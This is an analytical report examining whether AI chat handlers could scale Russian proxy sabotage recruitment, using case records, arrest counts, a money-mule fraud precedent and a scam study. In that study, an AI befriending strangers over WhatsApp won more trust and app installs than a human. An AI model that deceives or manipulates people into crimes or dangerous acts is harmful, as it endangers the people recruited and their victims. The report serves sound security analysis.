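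Coercion can also replace payment. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns* (2026) says Russian handlers blackmail some recruits by promising to make criminal cases against them disappear, and sometimes demand money from them. Ukraine has an interest in discouraging people from replying to Russian recruiters, but the claim fits the other evidence that payment is not always necessary.

In the invented example, then, the limit of 50 might disappear if the network cheated its recruits. This would hurt the network later if word spread and fewer people replied, or if agents who could have done a second job refused. Mensah and Reeves show that this doesn't always happen.

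### Checking the work

A handler who has never met his recruit and is hundreds of miles away has to decide whether to believe him. This is often easy with arson, because a large public fire needs little further verification. Mensah filmed the London fire and streamed it live to Earl, and it was soon in the news.

Smaller jobs take more of a handler's attention. Slidstvo.Info's *In Ukraine, Contract Saboteurs Fuel Propaganda About a Pro-Moscow Resistance* reports that Victor Gherus, 26, set fire to a bag wedged in the door of a cabinet and sent his handler the video. The handler replied that it was just a smouldering rag and that "we" would not get paid for it. The "we" suggests that the handler also had to satisfy someone above him, who might check the video again.

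Video can also be faked. Ukraine's military intelligence says it staged the death of Denis Kapustin, a Russian who commands a unit fighting for Ukraine, and produced a video of an apparent drone strike to deceive the Russian service that had ordered his killing. UNITED24 Media's *FPV Drones, Fake Death, Real Payoff* reports the agency's account. Both the agency and the outlet, which has links to the Ukrainian government, have reasons to advertise a success against Russia. Even so, the case shows that a handler whose only evidence is a recording has to worry that it was staged.

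It took an intelligence service to stage Kapustin's death, but AI could let ordinary recruits do something similar. Mulligan, the former CIA officer, argues that AI makes it easier for agents to fabricate information and harder for their handlers to notice. Fabrication used to take talent, because a fake source had to invent a believable life, remember his lies, and keep producing secrets that fitted with what the service already knew. Few people could do this for long, and those who had convincing forged photographs or documents had usually got them from an intelligence agency. Now a language model can help with the story, and an image generator can help forge the photographs and documents.

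Mulligan says an agent might do this because he has lost his access to real information, fears that the service will drop him, wants more money, or is working for the other side. People who never had access may also try it for the income. Mulligan's claim that agents "may already" be using AI this way is an informed warning rather than a finding, because he offers no cases and most of his article is about what American case officers should do.

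He is writing about spies who sell secrets, but the argument carries over to a recruit whom a network pays 400 euros to photograph an airfield. The recruit could stay at home and generate the photograph. A burnt warehouse is much harder to fake, because the handler can look for it in the news. Verification is therefore more likely to limit reconnaissance than to limit arson.

Extra recruits could even reduce the amount of useful information a network gets. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that its analysts can check 50 reports a week, chosen more or less at random. If half of all reports are genuine, they find about 25 genuine ones. AI handlers then bring in ten times as many reports, but the new recruits are less committed and have better tools for faking, so only one report in five is genuine. The analysts still check 50 reports a week but now find only about ten genuine ones.

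### The money-mule precedent

Florêncio and Herley made a similar argument about online bank fraud in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010). Criminals were stealing banking passwords in huge numbers, but Florêncio and Herley argued that a shortage of money mules limited how much money the criminals could steal. Money mules receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and forward it to the thief for a commission.

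The argument starts with an American rule, Regulation E, which limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. The rule would let a dishonest customer move her savings to another account she controlled, claim a thief did it, and get the money back from the bank. Banks can offer this protection only if a password alone isn't enough to send money away irreversibly and without a trace. Most banks want the customer to appear in person or confirm by phone for transfers they can't undo.

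A thief with a stolen password therefore has access to money that he can't keep. He solves this by sending, say, $100 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and sends $90 abroad by an irreversible method. When the victim complains, the bank refunds her and takes the $100 back from the mule. The victim and the bank have lost nothing, the thief has $90, and the mule is $90 worse off. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank bears the loss.

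The amount a thief can steal thus depends on how many mules he can recruit and how much each can forward, and extra stolen passwords are of little use if he has only a few mules.

A later paper, *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), added evidence on the size of the imbalance between stolen passwords and mules. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handled a single transfer. At that rate, using all the passwords from this one network would have required roughly 300,000 mules a year. The technology company Cisco claimed there could be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule.

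Sellers on criminal forums asked for at most about 5 per cent of an account's balance for its password. Florêncio and Herley inferred from these prices, too, that emptying the account was the difficult part, since nobody who could do it himself would give up 95 per cent of the money.

The price evidence is weaker than it looks. These were asking prices, and as far as the two researchers knew, no published study had observed a completed sale. They had also given a different explanation in earlier work, that buyers would not pay much for anything because the forums were full of cheats. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports that Krebs objected to another part of the argument, pointing out that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, whose losses Regulation E doesn't cover. This damages the claim that mules are the real victims, but thieves who rob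 a business still need someone to move the money.

The comparison with proxy networks holds in an important respect. Machines could harvest passwords in bulk, as AI could produce conversations in bulk, but each theft still needed a person, the mule, to put his own name to a transaction. Mules also didn't last long, because the fraud was discovered soon after they forwarded the money. Florêncio and Herley compared the passwords to a large lake drained by a narrow pipe of mules, so that stealing fewer passwords might not reduce the harm at all. By the same logic, stealing more passwords wouldn't increase the harm.

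The comparison breaks down at recruitment, because a handler recruits agents through conversation, while a password doesn't help a thief recruit a mule. Florêncio and Herley described managing mules, which is handler's work, as a hard problem in its own right, since a thief has to decide how much money to send through each one before the bank notices or the mule decides to keep it. They don't establish whether mules were scarce because few people would do the job or because recruiters lacked the time to find and manage them. If recruiters lacked time, an AI handler would have eased the shortage, and the precedent would support the handler-time view.

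Sabotage also lacks the stage that made fraud so difficult, which is getting money out of a banking system designed to stop thieves. An arsonist only has to start a fire. Florêncio and Herley themselves wrote at the end of the later paper that getting out with money is far harder than "simply smashing things up". They limited their argument to theft from American consumers.

### How the stages affect each other

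The worked example treats each stage as separate and fixed. Defenders of the handler-time view can reply that better handling would also increase what the network gets from the other stages, even if their capacity stayed the same.

The example assumes that recruits complete all 30 approved tasks, which is unrealistic given how often the Latvian paymaster's recruits took an advance and vanished. If recruits instead completed 18, an AI handler that could answer every question at once and keep nervous recruits engaged might raise that to 24. Output would then rise by a third without any more approvals.

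This would work only if recruits fail for reasons that more attention can fix, such as confusion or last-minute fear. Attention won't help with someone who only wanted the advance. It might also put some people off, if longer conversations give them more time to realise what they are getting into.

More conversations could also improve the quality of the 30 tasks. A handler with 4,000 prospects can choose the 30 most capable, while one with 40 has to take nearly everyone. Operational capacity depends on how serious the tasks are, so it would increase even though the total stayed at 30. But the handler would have to recognise capable people from their messages, and applicants exaggerate. The judge in Earl's case said that Earl had inflated his skills, contacts and experience, and that some of the Russians' replies showed they had realised this. They still gave him work, perhaps because they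 had nobody better or didn't much care.

AI might speed up the approvals too. Mulligan notes that businesses already use it to choose shop locations, and suggests that case officers could use it to choose sites for secret meetings. A sabotage network could use similar tools to find targets and prepare proposals. How much this helps depends on how much of the approval time officers spend on research. If research takes 50 minutes of an hour-long approval, removing it would let an officer approve six times as many tasks. If it takes ten minutes, he could approve only a fifth more.

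Checking could also become faster, since software can look through thousands of videos and reports. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, but adds that it would do less well in the field. The system also relies on facial movements, gaze and head position, so it is no use with a recruit who only sends text messages. AI would remove the limit on verification only if it got better at detecting fakes than recruits get at making them, or if the network stuck to tasks that it could confirm independently.

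The state could also delegate approval, and Russia shows some signs of tolerating more risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Hybrid Warfare Activities in Europe* (2026) says that Russian intelligence services are conducting more aggressive operations with a greater risk of exposure. Firstpost reports that Western intelligence officials believe former Wagner recruiters and propagandists are now the main people behind the Kremlin's sabotage in Europe. If so, the GRU has already handed much of the work to outsiders.

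Approval would stop being a limit, though, only if Russia's leaders also delegated the choice of targets and accepted that a machine or a contractor might cause deaths in a NATO country that nobody in Moscow had decided on. Privet Bot demanded to approve Earl's next fire, which suggests that Russia's leaders don't delegate that choice, at least for serious attacks.

Which stage limits a network also depends on what Moscow counts as success. RUSI's workshop participants stressed that even failed attacks spread fear and use up police time. A spokeswoman for KAPO, Estonia's internal security service, told OCCRP that the success of an attack "is not measured by the amount of property burned down". If the aim is mainly to alarm people, a network doesn't need skilled recruits, good targets or careful checking, and many clumsy attempts might be enough. Recruitment, targeting and checking would then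 limit it much less, and the number of people its handlers could talk to would matter more.

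## What case records show about where networks run short

Nobody outside the Russian services can see whether their proxy networks are short of handlers or willing recruits. Outsiders have attack counts, arrest totals, some court files and one academic dataset, and nearly all of this evidence concerns people who were caught.

### Attacks and arrests

ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 incidents to an earlier count of 110, for a total of 151 in the four years to February 2026. Only 12 of the 41 took place in the second half of 2025 or early 2026. The researchers found the other 29 retrospectively, and 20 of those took place in 2024.

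The only published breakdown by outcome covers the first 110 incidents. According to Vlasenko, the researchers classed 89 as carried out successfully and 21 as foiled, and warned that the real number of foiled plots was probably much higher because intelligence services don't always disclose them. The February update doesn't break down the new incidents by outcome.

There is also no separate category for failed attacks. In September 2024, a network run by Russian military intelligence tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian manufacturer that supplies Ukraine, and the second time the equipment didn't catch fire. So the 89 out of 110, or 81 per cent, shouldn't be read as the rate at which recruits deliver what they promise, since it also leaves out everyone who took an advance and did nothing.

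The 151 incidents across Europe in four years work out to about three a month. If each had taken one handler a month of full-time work, three or four handlers could have run them all. Handler time could be the limit only if handlers spent most of it on conversations that didn't lead to an attack. Suppose a conversation takes two hours and one in a thousand leads to an attack. Three attacks a month would then need about 40 full-time handlers, a real expense but one that a large intelligence service could afford.

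The true number of attacks could be much higher than 151. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, while the ICCT lists only 15 incidents in Germany for all four years, because it requires evidence that Russia was responsible and the police rarely identify the culprits. *Testing the waters* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that maps political violence, uses a looser standard and includes incidents in which observers strongly suspect a covert Russian role. If there were ten times as many attacks as the ICCT counted, the 40 handlers in the example would become 400, and the view that handler time limits these networks would be much more plausible.

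An Associated Press count, carried by Daily Sabah, found one arson or explosives plot in 2023, 26 in 2024 and six in the part of 2025 it covered. It included only incidents that Western officials had linked to Russia, its proxies or Belarus. A network limited by handler time would have needed many more handlers within a year to grow that fast, and a loss of handlers would not easily explain the later drop. A decision in Moscow to do more, and then less, would explain both changes more easily. But AP calls its data incomplete, and officials can take months to establish a link to Russia, so part of the drop may reflect late reporting.

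The numbers are much larger in Ukraine. The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* reports that the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU or SBU) arrested more than 800 Ukrainians in two years for crimes committed on Russian orders. The crimes include burning cars and railway equipment, reporting the positions of army units, and killing soldiers. Minors made up over a quarter of those detained for such crimes since 2024, and the youngest were 11.

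That is about 33 arrests a month. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "Bust FSB agent" chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* gives an earlier total of more than 600 people detained in 18 months, which is the same rate. By comparison, the ICCT has identified 172 perpetrators in the rest of Europe over four years, or fewer than four a month. The two figures measure slightly different things, and a country at war looks harder for saboteurs, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain fully.

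The gap matters because handlers could move from one campaign to the other. The largest group of perpetrators identified by the ICCT is people from former Soviet states who live elsewhere in Europe, most commonly Ukrainians. A Russian-speaking handler who recruits in Odesa could recruit many of them without learning another language. If Moscow wanted more attacks in Europe and lacked only handlers, it could have reassigned some. Perhaps it values attacks inside Ukraine more and has no handlers to spare. In that case, the number of attacks in Europe depends on Moscow's priorities as well as on how much time its handlers have.

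### What the reuse of agents indicates

The best dataset on individual agents comes from Bart Schuurman of Leiden University and covers 2022 to 2025. It grew from 127 people in the preprint, *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025), to 145 in the published article, *Russia's low-level agents*. Schuurman could include only people whose role had become known, so the dataset isn't a random sample of everyone Russia hired.

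Schuurman combined ordinary statistics with social network analysis, which maps people as points and their contacts as lines and examines how the lines are arranged. He found the compartmentalised hierarchy already described, not the many links between agents expected in a network of equals. This fits the court files, although missing evidence can produce the same picture. If two agents knew each other but investigators never found out, the analysis shows them as unconnected.

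More than a third of the agents took part in several operations. Shields, in *Russia's "Disposable" Agents*, puts the figure at nearly 40 per cent. According to Schuurman, more than a quarter worked in several countries. Euronews (2025), however, reported that handlers discard such agents after a mission and rarely use them again. Schuurman's count is better evidence than this general description, but it probably overstates how common reuse is, because agents who do more jobs have more chances to get caught.

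The effect can be large. Suppose 800 agents do one job each and 200 do three, and each job gives investigators a one-in-ten chance of later identifying the agent. They would identify 80 of the one-job agents and about 54 of the three-job agents. Repeat agents would then make up 40 per cent of the known cases but only 20 per cent of all agents. Early arrests have the opposite effect, because they stop agents who might have done more jobs, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

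The ICCT's numbers are also consistent with reuse. The ICCT found that roughly 90 per cent of perpetrators acted with at least one other person. If each of the 151 incidents had needed two people, there would have been 302 roles, but the ICCT knows of only 172 people. Either many of them took part more than once or the police never identified many others, and probably both.

Handlers may reuse the same people because they can't find new ones or because they don't have time to vet them. Schuurman's abstract describes low-level agents as "cheap and plentiful", which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of recruits, but that phrase is background to the study rather than one of its findings.

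A network may also reuse agents to develop their skills. Shields cites Mark Galeotti, a specialist in Russian politics and security, as saying that Moscow intends to build up agents' skills slowly for more ambitious operations. Riehle likewise argues that Russian services hope low-level agents will progress. The ICCT's case records offer some support. Perpetrators often began with very simple tasks for very small amounts of money, then took on bigger tasks for higher fees, in some cases major arson or explosives attacks.

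This pattern suggests that networks lack people they can trust with serious work, and that they use small jobs to find them. If handlers reused agents only to save time, we would expect more repeat jobs of the same kind, such as asking someone who had painted one wall to paint another. Nobody has published a count of how many repeat jobs were harder than the job before. Such a count would help separate the two explanations, though handlers who are short of time might also prefer a proven agent for a difficult job.

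### Finding someone for a serious job

A Polish case gives the closest view of a network trying to recruit for a serious job. According to *Ukrainian and Belarusian sentenced in Russian spy case*, from the Polish state news agency PAP, 16 citizens of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia worked for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, from at least January to June 2023. They put up cameras beside railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine, watched ports and an airport, and posted leaflets. An unidentified man who called himself Andriy led them over Telegram.

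Andriy also wanted to derail a train carrying military supplies. Prosecutors said he offered $10,000 and looked for people to do it both inside and outside the group. Handler time doesn't explain why he looked outside the group, because he was already in contact with people who had agreed to break the law for him and could have made each of them the offer in a few minutes. The more likely reason is that people who will hide a camera for money often won't derail a train, although he may also have wanted to keep his camera crew out of it.

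PAP's report doesn't make clear whether anyone accepted the offer. Its list of the group's payments includes $10,000 for attempting to derail a train, but that may be the amount offered rather than money anyone received.

The prices suggest which people are scarce. Members of the group got $5 for posting a leaflet and $300 to $400 for installing a camera, while the derailment was worth as much as $10,000. Most of that difference could be compensation for the risk of a long prison sentence, which would raise the price even if willing people were common. Still, Andriy could hardly have expected to find someone to do it for what a camera installation paid.

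In its wider set of cases, the ICCT found that about 15 per cent of perpetrators were ideologically committed. They often received several thousand euros, arguably because they were prepared to carry out more sophisticated attacks, while people who travelled to another country for a job mostly got a few hundred. Moscow would have less reason to pay its supporters so well if money alone attracted enough people for the difficult jobs.

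Russian services also make an effort to find experienced criminals. The ICCT describes operations organised from inside prisons. It also found multiple cases in which people wanted for or convicted of crimes in Russia suddenly disappeared from wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs. An AI handler can't remove someone from a wanted list, so more conversations couldn't replace this method. The network behind the November 2025 explosion on a Polish railway used three people who entered Poland for the attack and left immediately for Belarus. One of them reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence and had already taken part in a failed bombing in Ukraine.

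Around half of the perpetrators recorded by the ICCT didn't live in the country they attacked. For the second attempt on the Lithuanian manufacturer, a Russian and a Belarusian travelled from Spain. The network also sent a Cuban to assess the damage and used a Colombian intermediary based in Spain. All this travel may mean that the network lacked capable arsonists in Lithuania. The ICCT's explanation, which could also be true, is that someone who leaves the country at once is harder to catch.

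Ivan Stupak, who worked for the Ukrainian security service until 2015, says in *From minors to drug addicts*, on the Ukrainian television channel Pryamoy, that there are quite a few of these mass-market agents. But he says they are unprepared, burn out quickly, and usually supply basic information that anyone could find on a mapping service. This is one former officer's opinion, but it fits the Polish case, where Andriy had 16 people and still needed someone for the train.

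### How many people one handler runs

Ukrainian press releases are the best public source on how many agents share a handler. In one case, the SSU detained three unemployed people in the Kyiv, Kharkiv and Lviv regions who reported to the same serving FSB employee. In another, it caught four informants who worked independently but shared a handler. Ukrinform's *SBU neutralizes FSB agent network operating in six regions of Ukraine* describes nine agents, two of them local officials, who acted separately under one FSB officer. In its statement on that case, the SSU said it had identified the officer.

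Those agents mostly watched military sites and reported their locations. In a bombing case, the SSU detained nine people, five of them aged 14 or 15, and charged two FSB handlers in absentia. According to the SSU, Russian military intelligence used a longer chain for strikes on Kyiv and sabotage in the Odesa region, in which a career officer passed instructions to two agents through a liaison.

| Case | Known agents | Known handlers | Agents per handler |
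|---|---|---|---|
| Six regions of Ukraine, informants (Ukrinform) | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Four regions, planned bombings (SSU) | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Donetsk, Dnipropetrovsk and Kirovohrad regions, informants (SSU) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Kyiv, Kharkiv and Lviv regions, informants (SSU) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Kyiv and Odesa region, spying and sabotage (SSU) | 2 | 1 officer, 1 liaison | 2 |
| Poland, cameras and surveillance (PAP) | 16 | 1 leader, several other accounts | 16 at most |

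These figures are far below the dozens or hundreds that supporters of AI handlers hope for, and below the Stasi's ratio of about 20 informers per handling officer. But the SSU counts only the agents it caught in one operation, so the figures don't show that a Russian handler can manage only three or four people. The same officer may have had others it never found, or others it arrested in a different month and described in a different press release. If police catch one in five of a handler's agents, news reports will mention only four agents for a handler who has 20.

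The press releases also don't say how often the handler wrote to each agent or how many hours the work took him. An informant who sends a location once a week needs much less attention than a teenager who has agreed to collect a bomb. The ratios in the table don't reflect that difference, since the bombing case has more agents per handler than two of the three informant cases.

Each figure is a minimum only if the handler was one person. The nine informants communicated with their handler through anonymous chatbots, which several people could have staffed in shifts. The Polish group may also have had more than one handler. Its members wrote to Andriy, who also used the names Andrzej and Gabriel K., and to contacts called Barbados, Pink, Mara and Secret Chat. Five people sharing the work equally would have handled about three agents each, while one person using all the names would have handled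 16.

No published court record or leaked chat shows a Russian handler's complete list of recruits, but one trial in Zaporizhzhia may come closer. Slidstvo.Info's *From recruiting a teenager to sending explosives by post* examines the case against Kateryna Panfilova, whom investigators accuse of building an agent network for the FSB. According to the case files, she recruited people, gave them tasks and organised the delivery of explosives. She allegedly asked one recruit, a teenager, to watch a law enforcement officer and plan his murder. If the allegations are right, recruiting and logistics would have left her less time to handle each agent than the number of agents alone would suggest.

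Sasha, the recruiter, claimed to get 100 to 150 messages a day, which allows a rough check on how many people he was dealing with. He could be dealing with 10 to 15 people if each active recruit sends him ten messages a day, or 50 to 75 if each sends only two. Both rates are guesses, and some of his messages must have come from people who never did anything.

The strongest case evidence for the handler-time view comes from Ukrainian murders and bombings in which the recruit was deceived. The Irish Times reports that prosecutors believe a man claiming to be from Ukraine's security service contacted a soldier, Serhiy Shalaiev, in December 2024. Over the next three months he allegedly persuaded Shalaiev to rent flats near the activist Demyan Hanul, arranged for a woman to give him a weapon, and promised him a job for the killing. In another case, a supposed soldier told a woman he wanted to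 marry her, and she died carrying a parcel bomb to a police station for him, thinking it was a present for his grandmother.

Such deceptions need a patient handler who keeps his story consistent. Some handlers also watched over live video as young recruits carried bombs, and a person can properly follow only one such call at a time. An AI system that could maintain these relationships might considerably increase the number of deadly attacks, because a deceived recruit doesn't have to be willing to kill. The rival view's argument about scarce volunteers applies much less to these cases.

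Human labour may also be easier to expand than the handler-time view implies. Yuliia Khymeryk, an investigative journalist in Odesa, told The Irish Times that the FSB has "call centres" to find recruits in Ukraine. She didn't say how many people work in them. If she is right, the FSB can already hire in bulk for the early conversations, at least in languages that many Russians speak. AI would then make those conversations cheaper but might not make anything new possible.

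A handler also doesn't have to talk to everyone who takes part. Roughly 90 per cent of the perpetrators in the ICCT's data worked with others, so one contact can often bring in several people, as Dylan Earl's did in London. The ICCT says friends played a crucial part in recruiting the youngest perpetrators. In September 2025, Serbian police arrested 11 people linked to several incidents in France and Germany, including one in which pigs' heads were left outside mosques in and around Paris. A twelfth Serbian had reportedly trained them, and he was still at large when the ICCT published its update. Whoever gave him his orders may have needed to speak only to him.

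### Twenty million advertisements

On 23 November 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that more than 20 million "job" advertisements had appeared since the start of the year on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord* and LB.ua both reported the claim. The advertisements offered quick, easy money for simple tasks, with rewards from about $1,500 to $3,000. Most came from single-use accounts registered with phone numbers from India, Iran and several Middle Eastern countries.

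The claim comes from a party to the war, which has an interest in making European governments worry about Russian recruitment. The agency hasn't published its method. It is also unclear how many of the advertisements were Russian, since drug dealers and fraudsters also post offers of easy money. Phone numbers from India or Iran don't show who posted the advertisements, because anyone can buy accounts registered abroad.

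The number is also suspiciously close to one from earlier in 2026, when the news outlet Vot Tak counted more than 20 million similar posts on Telegram. The two counts could be independent, or the later claim could be the earlier figure attributed to the wrong platform. The detail about phone numbers fits Telegram better, since Telegram requires one to open an account and Discord normally doesn't.

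Taken at face value, the Discord figure comes to almost 1.9 million advertisements a month, against about three known incidents a month in the ICCT's count, or roughly 600,000 advertisements per incident. If only one in a hundred advertisements was Russian, there would still be about 6,000 per incident. Adding the 33 monthly arrests in Ukraine to the incident count lowers the ratio to about 50,000, before any adjustment for the Russian share.

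These ratios aren't success rates, because software can post the same text thousands of times and many copies may have had no readers. The advertisements also date from 2026, while most of the incidents date from earlier years. The comparison does show that networks aren't short of advertising, so an AI that wrote more of it would add little. It doesn't show whether the millions of posts produced few replies or more replies than anyone could answer.

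Oleh Kotiuzhanskyi, a Slidstvo.Info journalist, posed on Telegram as a 22-year-old woman from Kyiv who needed work and lived in an abusive household. According to IMI, a Ukrainian media organisation, he received a series of offers to commit arson within an hour of joining several job-search chats. A recruiter later offered him $5,000 to kill a soldier.

Handlers with more willing people than they could deal with would have little reason to pursue a new arrival within the hour, as they did here. But the first offers may have been standard messages that took seconds to send, and the person he invented looked especially easy to exploit. So the test suggests that handler time doesn't limit first contact, but handlers could still run short of time later, once a recruit needs instructions and encouragement.

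Ukraine's public reporting scheme also gives some idea of how many approaches fail. Euromaidan Press reports that people had sent a security service chatbot more than 5,000 reports of attempted recruitment. That is about eight times the number of people it says were detained over 18 months, though the two figures may not cover the same period. Each genuine report reflects a message or conversation that gained the handler nothing, and presumably many more people ignored an approach without reporting it. AI handlers would help with this wasted effort, but they would not make the people who reported an approach any more willing to be recruited.

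### Chinese and Iranian recruitment

Chinese intelligence was approaching people in bulk years before language models could hold a convincing conversation. *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media* (Aaltola, 2019) collects the official figures. In late 2017, Germany's domestic intelligence agency said that more than 10,000 Germans had been approached through fake LinkedIn profiles. A leaked French intelligence report put the number in France at 4,000, and American officials spoke of at least thousands of targets in the United States. These figures are old, and approaches have probably changed since.

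The German agency published details of eight fake accounts. If those eight made all the approaches, they contacted an average of about 1,250 people each. There may have been many more accounts, but even a much lower average would show that first contact can scale without AI. Aaltola describes how algorithms can pick out people with useful expertise, who then receive a stock message offering good money for a short report on a subject they know.

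The later steps took more work. Recruiters asked for longer reports, then for non-public material, and eventually invited the target on a paid trip to China. Aaltola thinks they probably made their final judgement of the person's value on that trip. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in financial trouble, received a LinkedIn message in 2017, travelled to China twice and later got 20 years in prison for handing over secrets. In a system like this, automation produces a long list of candidates, and people still have to assess the few who respond well.

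It is hard to judge how well the method worked. Aaltola says it has clearly succeeded from the Chinese point of view because it is still going on, but a service could also persist with a method that rarely works if each attempt takes almost no effort. The comparison with Russia is also limited, because Russia's minor jobs require no access to secrets. China wanted people who had that access, and they are scarce however many messages it sends.

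Iran's recruitment of Israelis looks more like the Russian method. Strangers on Telegram offer small sums for simple tasks, then ask for more serious ones. Israeli indictments cover only the people prosecutors could charge, not everyone the handlers wrote to, so they have the same weakness as the Ukrainian arrest figures.

The ICCT found that relatively few incidents in the Russian campaign took place in Scandinavia, despite the region's strong support for Ukraine. It suggests that Russia might have subcontracted some operations there to Iran, which has links to Foxtrot, a criminal network based in Sweden. This is a hypothesis, but a state short of handlers or recruits could also use an organisation that already has both.

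### What arrest data cannot show

Arrest records leave out agents who were never caught. If careful agents escape more often, the known cases will make a network's recruits look less capable than they are. A fall in arrests is also hard to interpret. The Ukrainian authorities say cases of child recruitment have fallen slightly because awareness has grown and more young people report approaches. Handlers may also have become better at avoiding detection, or moved on to adults.

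A bigger problem for this dispute is that case records omit the applicants handlers never answered. Someone who answers an advertisement and never hears back hasn't committed a crime, so no court will open a file on him. Suppose 1,000 willing people apply to one network, its handlers have time for 100 of them, and police catch ten. Suppose only 100 people apply to a second network, its handlers answer them all, and police again catch ten. The arrest records could be identical, even though an AI handler would greatly expand the first network and do almost nothing for the second.

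Police could tell a shortage of recruiters' time from a shortage of willing people if they seized a recruiter's account with its full history, including the messages he never answered. Many of these accounts delete their messages automatically. Even a complete history would cover only one recruiter, but it would show how long he and the people willing to work for him each waited for the other.

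## Whether AI can do a handler's work

An AI handler that is only about as good as the person it replaces would still help a network that is short of handlers' time, because it can hold many more conversations. It would need to be better than a person if the network is instead short of people willing to commit serious crimes, since it would have to persuade people who turn human handlers down. There is fairly good evidence that AI can match an ordinary handler in conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can talk reluctant people into dangerous acts.

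The closest experiment concerns romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks, then talks him into putting money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) examined how far AI could take over this work, using interviews with people who had done it and a week-long trial. The job has a lot in common with running a saboteur over Telegram, since in both cases someone directs a stranger by text message without ever meeting him.

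### How scam syndicates divide the work

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how the compounds work than of how common each practice is.

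The scam has three stages, which Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message large numbers of strangers and drop the unpromising ones. In the Line stage, they chat with the rest every day for weeks or months to build trust. In the Sinker stage, someone persuades the victim to invest, shows him false profits and presses him to put in more money.

The researchers worked out the roles of the roughly 300 staff in one division in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking survivors had sketched and staffing figures that its personnel department confirmed. About 87 per cent of the staff, or some 260 people, worked on contact and trust-building, mostly through scripted text conversations. The other 13 per cent handled extraction, management, money laundering and the technical systems.

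The 87 per cent is the share of staff whose work looks suitable for a language model. It comes from a single division and doesn't show that a model has done the work, but it does allow a rough upper limit on the gain. If AI took over all the contact and trust-building, and the syndicate could retrain all 300 people for the work that the other 13 per cent do now, they could deal with at most 7.7 times as many victims (100 ÷ 13) before that work filled all their time. This is a big increase, but far smaller than the thousandfold increase that computing power alone would allow.

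The compounds also show how many conversations people can manage without an AI handler. Workers there manage dozens at once. If each managed 24, the 260 people in this division kept more than 6,000 conversations going. The Stasi's ratio was slightly lower, at about 20 informers per handling officer.

Gressel and colleagues report, however, that workers dropped people who were poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because building trust took so much labour. This supports the view that handler time is a limit, at least for fraud, although those people would presumably have been less profitable.

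### What the syndicates had automated

From late 2024 the researchers asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said that workers used ChatGPT every day to improve their style, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. A person still copied the text into the conversation. Fewer than 35 per cent of the 34 described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once.

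Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, or even a fully automated trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

That obstacle would matter less to a Russian service that pays its handlers. The $15,000 a month that Sasha claimed to earn would pay for a lot of computing. Replacing someone like Griķis, who made about 400 euros a month, would save much less. AI has also become cheaper since many of these interviews took place.

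The syndicates kept the extraction stage for people. All 145 insiders said that workers who had won a victim's trust handed him over to senior specialists. This stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The specialist has to improvise, notice changes of mood and answer objections immediately, while managing the fake investment platform and the stolen money. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even after AI takes over the earlier conversations.

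### The seven-day trial

The trial tested the trust-building stage. The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. They asked each volunteer to chat with two partners over WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other an AI, but the volunteers didn't know this. Of the 32 who started, 22 finished, and the researchers say the other ten left for reasons unrelated to the study.

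On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. About 46 per cent did so for the AI and 18 per cent for the human. Volunteers also rated the AI higher overall on standard trust questionnaires (p = 0.007), with the clearest difference in emotional trust and a sense of connection. They rated the AI as more reliable too, but chance could plausibly explain that gap (p = 0.076).

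The result for compliance is less certain than the result for trust. Going by the percentages, about ten of the 22 volunteers installed the app for the AI and four for the human. Each volunteer received both requests, so the comparison depends on how many agreed to only one. If the four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, the p-value is about 0.18, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference.

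The two requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some volunteers may simply have found a productivity app more useful.

The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their regular work at the university. Professional scammers would probably have done better, because they have months of practice and many work under threat of violence. The comparison may be fairer for proxy networks, since nothing suggests, for example, that anyone had trained Griķis to build relationships.

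The volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". Its advantage may therefore have come largely from attention, which a busy human handler has to ration. That would support the view that handler time limits proxy networks, because the AI would do better by having more time for each person, without any special talent for manipulation.

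However, the trial can't show how many recruits would stop replying to an AI. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, but real recruits can stop whenever they like, as many of Griķis's did.

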